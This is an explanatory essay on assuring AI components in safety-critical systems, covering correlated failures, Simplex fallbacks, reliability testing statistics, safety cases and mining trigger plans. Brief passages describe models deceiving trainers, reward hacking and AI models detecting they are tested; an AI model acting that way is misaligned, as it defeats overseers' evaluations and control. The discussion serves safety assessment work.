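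Each new layer shrinks the product on the right but leaves γ unchanged. If γ is larger than the target, nobody can prove that the system meets the target just by improving the separate layers. At the bay γ is 0.005 and the target is 0.004, so the company would have to reduce what the sensors have in common. This limits only what anyone can demonstrate from those assumptions, because in a real incident one layer might survive the common event. The company would need evidence of that before including it in the calculation.

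Getting that evidence is harder than doing the calculation. For conventional equipment, engineers estimate the beta factor with a structured checklist. Eslamimehr proposes measuring shared misses in exercises where people deliberately attack the system or change its conditions. In the bay, the company could stage leaks and count how often both sensors miss. In 100 staged leaks, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.25 if the sensors were independent and 0.7 if they shared 10 percent of their failures. The trial would find no joint misses about 78 percent of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second, so the company could not tell from finding none whether it had met the target.

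### Why learned layers fail together

Safety engineers first met the problem of redundant components failing together in ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system chooses among their outputs by vote, on the assumption that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 versions written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, explained that some inputs are harder than others, so programs with no code in common still tend to fail on the same ones.

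This explanation applies to the loading bay. The detector and the camera work on very different principles, but a very small leak produces little gas for the detector and a faint plume for the camera. Such a leak would also be hard to detect with meters that compare the amount pumped out with the amount reaching the tanker. The last row of the table assumes an independent sensor, which would be hard to find for small leaks.

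Two learned components usually have much more in common than that. If the company installed a second camera program to check the first, the two might well share:

- training pictures, including the staged exercise on a wet day that taught both to look for wet ground
- a base model, meaning a large model that both suppliers started from and then adapted to leaks
- the camera itself, so that low sun blinds both programs at once
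- the rules for labelling, so that both learned to ignore plumes below a certain size

TR 5469 is too optimistic on this point. It describes independently trained models as unlikely to produce errors on the same test cases. Knight and Leveson found this assumption false for independently written programs, and there is more reason to expect shared errors from models trained on similar data. The report's next recommendation, to combine redundancy with different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and types of AI, is better. It also suggests that developers use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can only find causes that someone thought to include.

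There are some measurements of this effect in AI systems that review the work of others. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to such reviewers. By their formula, n reviewers whose misses have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, that number never exceeds two, however large the panel. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 under this formula. So buying models from different companies helps, but less than the number of companies would suggest.

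Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. They calculate that ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, nine of the ten techniques would add no protection.

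Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they liked; in another, an AI does the rating under written rules; in the third, a weaker supervisor's judgements train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

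- capability that becomes extreme or jumps suddenly
- a model that starts to deceive its trainers early in training
- narrow training, such as practice at writing insecure code, that produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas
- tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations

A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three layers would suggest. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering involves finding and altering the signals inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, and that both are threatened only by behaviour that does not generalise.

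This is a useful way to choose research, but weak evidence about any actual system. The assessments are yes, no or unclear, with no probabilities, so nobody could calculate a beta factor from them. Some are also debatable. For one technique, in which a person splits a task into parts for weaker AIs, the table lists no danger of deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that both may occur. They call the analysis highly exploratory. Their central claim is that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be more useful as an additional layer than a more reliable one that fails when the other layers do, and this does not depend on the details of the assessments.

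### The Simplex architecture

If learned safeguards tend to fail together, engineers can instead protect the learned component with a safeguard that is not learned. Lui Sha developed this idea for control systems as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers can verify, as a backup. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system enters an unsafe region. Engineers therefore do not have to prove that the complex controller is reliable, only that the monitor will switch in time and that the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.

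This arrangement suits the pump-speed software at the loading bay, because a pressure sensor can detect when the speed is too high and stopping the pump is safe. Pressure may keep rising for a moment after the pump stops, so the switch has to act before the hose reaches its maximum pressure. But the limit must not be too low either. TR 5469 warns that tight limits can make the learned component behave like the limiter. The company could then have saved money by installing only the limiter.

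Perception is harder, because a driverless car must detect an obstacle before any controller can brake for it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, whose safety layer uses a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm with no trained model. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If the trained system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

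The formula implies a maximum safe speed. With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.2 metres for b, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre high from 40 metres away. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from speeds of up to √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to detect the obstacle in time for the car to stop.

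Perception Simplex brakes too often because it has no lane information, so it may make an emergency stop for a car parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex is designed to correct this by letting the two layers pass information in both directions.

The safety layer sends the trained planner a list of the limits its plan would break, and the planner generates a new plan. If that plan also fails the check, the safety layer takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the resulting action is always safe. The proof is short because every action either has passed the check or is the safety layer's own safe action. The guarantee depends almost entirely on three assumptions: the check never approves an unsafe action, the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.

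The safety layer in turn uses the trained system's estimate of lane positions, so that it can brake fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane and only ease off for one in the next lane. Safety standards usually forbid this kind of dependence. The paper proves that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection is correct, meaning that a missed obstacle alone cannot cause a collision. It also proves that the safety layer must not use any trained output on which the obstacle detector depends, because one mistake could then cause errors in both layers.

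The proofs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. The guarantee still holds if an obstacle moves away from the car, so it covers some motorway driving. It does not cover someone walking across the road, so it would not have covered the accident in Tempe.

Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption about lanes by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. That is true, but the risk still gets worse when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The risks are then:

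| Design | Risk when both detectors fail | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 1 and f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.2 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.6 |
| Trained system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 1.0 |

The formulas come from the paper, and the numbers are only an illustration. Their importance depends on how often both detectors fail at once. In the experiments, one trained network supplied both the lanes and the obstacles. Bansal and colleagues treat the two outputs as independent because neither feeds into the other, but a fault in a shared part of the network could corrupt both. The beta factor measures this kind of shared failure, and the paper does not estimate it.

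Each design was tested in simulation, with ten runs per situation. When the trained system missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, it crashed in every run without Simplex, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a separate simulator used to test replanning, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. No test combined both directions of communication in one car. The results support the claim that Synergistic Simplex brakes less often, but the safety claim depends on the proofs and their assumptions.

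### When no simple fallback exists

A Simplex design needs a simple check that detects the danger and a simple action that ends it. Many learned components lack one or the other.

The camera at the loading bay lacks that check. Closing the valve is a simple safe action, but the camera's worst error is failing to trigger it, and no conventional program can detect that error from the same image. The gas detector is a useful backup, though it has blind spots of its own. Chatbots have a similar problem. Refusing to answer is simple, but the software that identifies dangerous answers is normally another trained model. TR 5469 allows developers to build a monitor with AI if they can justify how independent it is of the component it monitors.

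Some systems, such as mine fans or a car in a fast lane, do not always have a safe action available, so a proof that assumes one is of no help. Designers can sometimes make the assumption true by restricting the operating conditions, for instance by keeping the car on roads with a hard shoulder.

Giving the safety layer a simpler task can also help. The scanner in Perception Simplex cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a post, and engineers can verify it partly because it only has to detect that something is there. The drawback is that the car stops for things it could safely have driven past.

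If none of this works, the company can reduce what depends on the learned component. Suppose it keeps people out of the loading bay for most of the loading, so that someone is present a tenth of the time instead of half. The risk with no safeguards falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 deaths a year, and the required risk reduction falls from a factor of 250 to 50. The gas detector, the valve and flow meters that miss 1 leak in 10 would together reduce the risk by a factor of 167 if the detector and meters failed independently. If they shared enough failures that both missed 1 leak in 60, the factor would still be about 57. The camera could then stay as an addition at Level C, because the bay would meet its target even if the camera missed every leak.

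## Showing before use that the component is reliable enough

The loading-bay calculations relied on the camera missing no more than 1 leak in 20. To justify that figure, the company can stage leaks and count how many the camera misses.

### How many staged leaks

Suppose the camera misses each leak with probability p, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it detects n leaks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 20, that chance is 0.95 for one leak, 0.60 for ten and just under 0.05 for 59. So if the camera detects all 59, either it misses fewer than 1 leak in 20 or it has had the kind of luck that comes less than one time in 20. Engineers call this 95 percent confidence. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives the number of trials for any other limit:

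(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed limit on misses | Staged leaks needed, with no miss | Years until the bay has that many real leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 118 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 250 | 748 | 1,496 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For small limits, 3 divided by p is close enough.

The 95 percent means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a run without failures would have had at most a 5 percent chance, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that this particular camera is good enough.

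Many good cameras would fail the test. A camera that misses only 1 leak in 100, one-fifth of the miss rate the company has set as its limit, has a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. The company could instead plan 93 trials and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence, but it has to choose that plan before testing starts. If it plans 59 trials and extends the test to 93 only after a miss, the chance of accepting a camera that misses 1 leak in 20 rises from about 5 percent to 7.5 percent.

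False closures are easier to test for because the test doesn't require a leak. The company can connect the camera to a recorder instead of the valve and leave the camera running. Three years without a false alarm would give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one a year, and cameras running in forty similar bays could accumulate those three years in about a month.

### Failure rates too small to test

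Staging a few hundred leaks is feasible, but some industries need failure rates far too low to show with that many tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They do not consider this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years.

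For a limit of one failure in 100 million hours, the formula requires about 300 million hours of testing without a failure. That is 34,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for a thousand copies running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the same argument using the expected time to the first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years on average to see one fail.

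Butler and Finelli also examine the likely ways around this, such as fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for an airliner after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

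Another approach is to combine several programs and assume that they fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

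Testing faster than real time helps when a system rarely has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the same target requires over a million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives an input a month. The loading bay is closer to the second system, because real leaks come every two years, while a staged one takes minutes. The company can therefore use staged leaks to test a limit per leak that it could never verify by waiting for real ones.

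Littlewood and Strigini put the limit of testing in a form that is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure has to observe a billion such hours first or start with strong evidence of another kind.

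### Counting earlier evidence conservatively

Bayesian inference is a way to include that other evidence. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has enough evidence to justify a complete prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the parts the assessor had to invent can strongly affect the resulting estimate.

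Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extend to driverless cars, requires only a partial statement that the assessor can defend. At the loading bay, this might be 80 percent confidence that the camera misses no more than 1 leak in 100. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. For n trials without a miss, that prior puts the 80 percent at exactly 1 in 100 and the other 20 percent just above the limit of 1 in 20, where bad cameras are hardest to detect. The confidence that the camera meets the limit is then:

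0.8 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

The assessor's probability reaches 95 percent after 38 trials, or after 72 if it starts at 50 percent instead of 80. Unlike the figure in the table, this is a probability about the camera itself.

The saving is justified only if there is good evidence for the 80 percent. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Three successful cameras from the same supplier would therefore justify 80 percent. But counting each camera as a success requires knowing that it misses no more than 1 leak in 100, which takes 299 trials per camera according to the table. Simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods are a better source of prior confidence, according to Zhao and colleagues.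 The gas detector fits that description much better than the camera.

Poor records can make a conservative calculation too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies an alarm that can miss a danger or sound without one. In the paper's example, the alarm handles about 900 billion cases correctly and then fails once. To regain 95 percent confidence, an assessor who records the kind of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct cases, roughly a thousand times as many as one who records only that the alarm failed.

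In another version of the example, no number is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good alarm makes only one kind of error, such as false alarms. A single miss contradicts that possibility, so under the worst-case prior only bad alarms remain. The numbers are illustrative and far from anything at a chemical works, but the company should still log misses and false closures separately from the first day, which is easy to do.

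Which prior is conservative also depends on the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for surviving the next m uses, so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation.

### Two conditions that learned components break

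All these calculations require the trials to resemble use and the component to stay the same. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet for a relay.

The camera's trials will differ from use in ways that are hard to avoid. People stage leaks on convenient days, probably with a harmless vapour, from the coupling that is easiest to reach. (Some general-purpose AI models can also detect that they are being tested.) Even a well-chosen random sample can miss the conditions that matter. If 2 percent of leaks happen in low sun, 59 randomly timed trials have a 30 percent chance of including none of them. This is why *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, uses separate failure probabilities for different situations instead of one overall rate.

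The National Academies' findings explain why this is more than bad luck. Learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture only some of their surroundings and partly because the components are inherently statistical. The committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. This sweeping conclusion applies better to driverless cars than to the inspection of well-defined weld images, but it does apply to the camera, which has to work in whatever weather the bay gets.

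The National Academies also identify assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Suppose the camera has a novelty detector, a program that raises an alarm when a picture is unlike anything in training. Engineers test it by holding back some unusual pictures from training and seeing whether it flags them. The result is valid only if the surprises they thought of resemble those that will occur in use, and running more trials of the same kind does not help check this.

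A long run of success can become less reassuring as it gets longer. In Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, an assessor who has some doubt that the trials are independent gains confidence at first as successes accumulate, then gradually loses it. A very long run without failure can mean that conditions have stayed easy, as they might have for a camera that has worked perfectly through a dry summer.

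The second condition fails whenever someone retrains the camera. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, with no upper limit on the damage, so the count of successful trials starts again after a repair. Zhao and colleagues allow an exception when a simple safety subsystem handles most failures, because the reliability of the whole car may then stay constant, as a first approximation, while the learned part changes.

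A change of surroundings also violates the condition, although the old evidence is still somewhat useful. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to a setting with fewer adverse situations and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the conservative confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, but adding more old evidence barely raises it further.

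### The safety case and the AMLAS method

Trial results mean little without reasons to think that the trials resemble use, and a safety case records those reasons. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, define a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and states the argument's assumptions.

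Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS, produces a safety case for a trained component in six stages. Their worked example is software that detects stop signs for a driverless car, but the stages also suit the camera.

In the first stage, scoping, the team describes the bay, the equipment and the camera's job, and sets the camera's safety requirements without mentioning machine learning. For example, the camera must detect 19 out of 20 leaks above a stated size, soon enough for the valve to close within ten seconds, and cause no more than one false closure a year.

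In the requirements stage, the team turns these into measurable properties of the model. The stop-sign detector has to find a sign in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres, and the car gets several frames in which to see each sign. The camera team must be careful about relying on repeated frames, because ten frames of one plume in the same light are nearly the same picture. Software that missed half of all frames could therefore easily miss all ten, whereas it would do so in only about one in 1,000 leaks if the frames were independent.

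The team also lists the variations that the model must handle. Paterson and colleagues use six for the stop signs, including rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels. That makes 1,728 combinations, and testing each one 59 times would take 101,952 trials. That is too many leaks to stage, so the team has to group the conditions and argue in the safety case that, for instance, rain and glare rarely coincide.

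The data stage covers the pictures used for training and testing. They should be relevant to the bay, accurately labelled, balanced between leaks and ordinary scenes, and complete enough to include every listed variation. Pictures from a single staged exercise on a wet day would not be complete enough. The team collects separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and verification. The developers must have no part in collecting or managing the verification set.

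During the learning stage, the developers log the reasons for their decisions as they train several candidate models. If more than one candidate meets the requirements, they pick the one that best balances missed leaks against false closures. Both errors affect safety, since false closures strain the hoses.

For verification, a separate team tests the chosen model on pictures that the developers have never seen. Paterson and colleagues want these pictures to be realistic but to include a larger share of difficult cases than usual. This helps find weaknesses, but the miss rate in the test then doesn't represent the miss rate in use. The company therefore needs a second set of trials that match real conditions before it can apply the formula. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests by showing that small changes to a picture do not alter the model's answer, but the techniques do not yet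 work for many of the large networks used in industry.

The deployment stage checks that the model still works on the equipment at the site. A small computer beside the bay might run a compressed version with less precise numbers, so the team repeats the verification tests there. The team also records its assumptions about the site and plans how to monitor them, because use can reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. For example, once an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use, staff discovered that it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. This led that system's team to reconsider its hazard analysis.

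Teams have also applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These projects show that people can follow the method, but not that systems assured with it have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise requirements for a model, how to justify the data from a safety point of view, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. The first two questions largely determine whether the camera's "19 in 20" is meaningful.

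### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS deals mainly with models trained on labelled examples. The pump-speed software at the loading bay could instead learn through reinforcement learning, trying speeds in a simulator and receiving a numerical reward for fast, safe filling. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning, under the name AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

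The software produces its own experience, so the team has no fixed set of examples to inspect. The data stage instead produces three plans, for training, internal testing and independent verification. The team judges the simulator by the same four properties as a data set. The developers also log the reward formula, because the software may find a way to score well while behaving badly, which researchers call reward hacking. The pump software, for example, might learn to fill in fast bursts that strain the hose. Spotting this usually requires a record of whole sequences of actions, so the error log has to include those as well as single outputs.

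Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10 percent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2 percent of the time, hit an obstacle 7.56 percent of the time, and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. This met all three requirements, so the developers passed it to the verification team, who ran 250 trials with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle. In these trials, it reached its goal only 57.6 percent of the time and spent an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, so it went back for more work.

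The example makes a good argument for a verification team that looks for problems, but its statistics are too weak to support its claims, even though its safety case follows every stage. A result of 60.2 percent in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate below 58 percent, so it does not demonstrate 60 percent with 95 percent confidence. An average of 15.94 steps also does not show that every mission stayed under 20.

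### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the component is reliable enough. By the time they start, the company may have bought the camera and announced when it will go into service. They look for evidence in favour and find a justification for each gap. In the stop-sign example, one requirement is that the training images represent what the car's own camera will see. The images came from a different camera, and the justification is that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. This may well be true, but a writer could give the same justification for a camera that differs in some way that matters.

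Independent review is the usual remedy. AMLAS requires independent verification, and the National Academies want the verification team to write its own data requirements. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements separately, since close agreement would suggest that the requirements are valid. Review is less useful if the reviewers and developers rely on the same staged leaks, because both will then miss the same problems.

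Another remedy is to record doubts as part of the argument. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad describe in their 2026 paper, requires the writer to explicitly address "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. At the loading bay, one defeater would be that staged plumes are thicker than real ones. The writer has to answer it with evidence or mark it as unresolved, so that the manager who signs the case can see it. This only works for doubts that someone has thought of and feels free to write down.

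UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, adds a check that depends less on the attitude of the people writing the safety case. The National Academies cite it as a good example of how to develop safety cases, which should support every claim with evidence and reasoning and be revised as the product changes. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that would show a particular claim in the case to be false.

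Measuring the assumptions behind the claim is more practical than using the number of missed leaks as the indicator, because at 1 miss in 20 the bay would have only one missed leak every 40 years on average. The camera in the earlier example misses 20 percent of leaks in low sun and none at other times, so it meets the limit of 1 in 20 only while no more than a quarter of leaks happen in low sun. The company can count the hours of loading in low sun every week. If they exceed a quarter of all loading hours, the argument no longer holds, even if the camera has not yet missed a leak.

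Indicators of this kind seem to be the best answer to the charge of advocacy, but they are available only once the camera is operating. In the meantime, the company can follow ONR's advice to begin with stricter controls. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes a numerical version of this approach for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator expands the fleet in stages and uses conservative Bayesian estimates of how likely the cars are to keep running without failure.

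## How industry builds a staged response to rising risk

Evidence gathered before use leaves some doubt about any safeguard, so hazardous industries also need a graded response to risk that rises during operation. Researchers and official inquiries have closely examined some mines' trigger action response plans after accidents, so much is known about how these plans fail.

### The parts of a plan

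Deep mining puts rock under so much stress that it can burst into a tunnel. Workplace Safety North's *Reference Document for Developing Trigger Action Response Plan (TARP)* (2025) is a guide to writing plans for this hazard in Ontario. Seismic activity caused five of the seven deaths from ground failure in the province's underground mines between 2000 and 2023.

A plan starts with normal conditions, which the guide defines as those expected from the mine's design and from how the rock usually reacts. Three alert levels follow. Staff investigate at Level 1, fix the problem at Level 2 and stop at Level 3. One of the guide's examples uses instruments that measure how far the rock has moved between two anchor points in a drill hole.

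| Level | Movement | Rate of movement compared with the past | First action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Under 10 mm | Constant | Carry on with regular inspections | None |
| 1 | 10 to 20 mm | Up to 120 percent | Inspect and scan the area, and close it if it is badly deformed | 5 days |
| 2 | Over 20 mm | Over 120 percent | Stop work, close the area, inspect it and assess the risk | Immediately |
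| 3 | Over 30 mm | Over 150 percent | Stop work, close the area, then repair it or abandon it for good | Immediately |

Each action needs someone responsible for it as well as a deadline. In the guide's examples, a worker who finds damage tells the supervisor, the mine's rock engineers inspect it and design the repair, and production planners schedule the work. Ontario law requires mines to identify who is responsible for responding to seismic events. WorkSafe WA wants plans to state separately what workers, supervisors and managers do at each level.

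The plan also has to state when staff may return to a lower level. In the guide's example, nobody, not even an inspector, may enter an area closed after a large seismic event until the rock engineers approve a re-entry permit. If the plan relies on a reading that can recover on its own, the return point should be well inside the normal range. In an example from EPA Victoria's *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program*, an industrial site stops releasing water when the water's pH falls below 4 and starts again only when the pH is back between 6 and 8. If the site restarted at 4.1, small fluctuations could keep switching the discharge on and off.

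Triggers must be far enough apart for staff to act between them. EPA Victoria suggests setting three triggers at 75, 85 and 95 percent of a limit, such as 0.01 milligrams of arsenic per litre of discharged water. The time left at each trigger is the remaining gap to the limit divided by the rate of rise. If the arsenic rises by 0.0005 milligrams per litre a day, the operator has five days between the first trigger and the limit, and one day after the last. At ten times that rate, those times fall to 12 hours and 2.4 hours, and a laboratory that takes a day to return results would report the first trigger after the water had passed the limit.

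The Ontario guide includes a plan for failure of the monitoring system itself, under which the mine treats missing data as an increase in risk. If a few sensors fail, an electrician goes to repair them during the same shift. If the whole system fails, the mine closes its high-risk areas and stops production blasting. If the failure lasts and workers in several places report large events, everyone goes to the surface.

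Some of the guide's other examples need more work. For rock that falls into an open stope, a large excavated chamber, "normal" means less than 5 tonnes. Level 1 starts above 50 tonnes for an ordinary fall and above 5 tonnes for a rockburst, so an ordinary fall of 20 tonnes that damages nothing has no level. In the table above, 25 millimetres of movement at a constant rate is also hard to classify, because the guide does not make clear whether both conditions must hold. Several Level 3 triggers are serious injuries or deaths, and by then the plan can only be used to organize a rescue.

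### Process plants and nuclear plants

Chemical plants build much of their staged response into equipment. A control system keeps a quantity such as pressure within its normal range. If the pressure rises above that range, an alarm alerts an operator, who tries to correct it. If the pressure keeps rising, an interlock automatically stops a pump or closes a valve. An emergency shutdown can then bring a whole unit to its safe state.

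At the loading bay, the gas detector might sound an alarm at 10 percent of the lowest concentration that can burn, close the supply valve at 20 percent, and shut down all loading at the works at 40 percent. If the gas climbs from 10 to 20 percent in 30 seconds, an operator who needs five minutes to respond cannot do so before the valve closes, so the company should not count the alarm as a protection layer. An interlock works without anyone having to make a decision during a leak, but it responds only to the measurement its designers chose. A written plan can also use what people notice, such as a haze or an odd smell.

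American nuclear plants use four emergency classes set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most plants link the three most serious classes to the barriers that hold in radioactive material: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building.

| Class | Condition | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may have weakened, but staff expect no release that needs action outside the plant | Inform state and local authorities |
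| Alert | Safety may have weakened substantially, for example because the cladding or the cooling system is failing | Bring in extra technical staff |
| Site area emergency | Equipment that protects the public has failed or probably will, for example because two barriers are failing | Staff all the emergency centres |
| General emergency | Core damage is under way or close, and containment may fail | Recommend that people nearby shelter or leave |

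A nuclear plant has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once signs of one are available, and another 15 to notify the authorities. Its emergency classes cover every kind of accident at the plant, whereas a mine writes a separate plan for each hazard. Nuclear operators also have less freedom than mines to change their triggers, because they need the NRC's approval for any change that would make the emergency plan less effective.

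### Cliff's rules and the faults he saw

Cliff sums up the weak plans he saw in coal mines as four levels: normal, abnormal, really abnormal and evacuate. At both middle levels, the only action is to tell the ventilation officer, so nobody does anything about the gas until it is time to evacuate. One reason is that managers are reluctant to pay to pump in inert gas that the mine may not need. Another is that people who have never experienced a fire or explosion may not appreciate how bad one can be.

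Other plans relied on gas readings that were a poor guide to the hazard, or assumed that risk would rise slowly. Some mines had copied their triggers from other mines, or had kept old triggers after changing the ventilation or the speed of mining. They then evacuated when those triggers were reached.

When readings approached the evacuation trigger, one of the most common responses was to hold a meeting to raise the trigger. Staff at these meetings assumed that nothing was wrong. They may sometimes have been right, since Cliff describes cases in which carbon monoxide rose slowly for days, crossed a trigger and then stayed just above it. But people who will lose production if they evacuate are poorly placed to judge at the last moment whether anything is wrong. Cliff wants mines to review triggers while conditions are normal, and to change them only after detailed analysis.

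He also proposes that a level should escalate automatically if it lasts too long. For example, a mine that stays at the advisory level for more than a week would move to alert. Some mines had been at the advisory level for many months. When that happens, either the controls are not working and the mine needs stronger ones, or the trigger is wrong and the mine should correct it. The time limit has to suit the hazard, since a week would be far too long for one that develops in hours.

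Cliff's eight rules mostly address these faults. A plan should be simple enough to follow on a night shift, have the people and equipment it requires, and focus on prevention through early detection. The people who set its triggers need to know in detail what is normal and to get the best advice available, including from outside the mine. The mine also needs good monitoring and regular reviews, and someone must check that staff carry out every required action on time.

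He also suggests that the plan name the instrument that decides whether a reading has crossed a trigger, because at some mines two gas analysers gave conflicting answers. He recommends that staff prepare early. If the trend suggests that gas will reach a trigger on Saturday, they can set up the inert gas equipment on Thursday, when the people who know how to do it are at work.

The 1994 explosion at the Moura No. 2 mine in Queensland, which killed 11 miners, is a good reason to include triggers for the rate of change. Carbon monoxide rose more than four times as fast as in earlier sealings, but only the speed was unusual, so a trigger set above the earlier readings would have missed the danger.

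Graham's ratio, which compares the carbon monoxide produced with the oxygen used up, was a second warning sign. It was above 0.8, which had not happened after earlier sealings and indicated that the coal was oxidizing rapidly. Since the atmosphere was also flammable, Cliff concludes that, with hindsight, there were good grounds to evacuate. To set a rate trigger beforehand, a mine would also need to know how often gas rises that fast without an explosion.

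### The Grosvenor explosion

On 6 May 2020, a methane explosion seriously burned five workers at Grosvenor, a Queensland coal mine run by Anglo American. In *Report Part II* of the state's inquiry, Martin and Clough (2021) examined the explosion and 27 earlier incidents, all since July 2019, in which methane had reached at least 2.5 percent.

At Grosvenor, a machine cut coal along a long underground face, and the roof behind it collapsed as it advanced. Methane from the surrounding coal collected in this collapsed area, called the goaf. Wells from the surface drained some of the gas, and ventilation diluted the rest. Martin and Clough found that the mine repeatedly cut coal faster than the drainage could handle. The drainage could handle about 70,000 tonnes of coal a week in the section that the mine worked in 2020.

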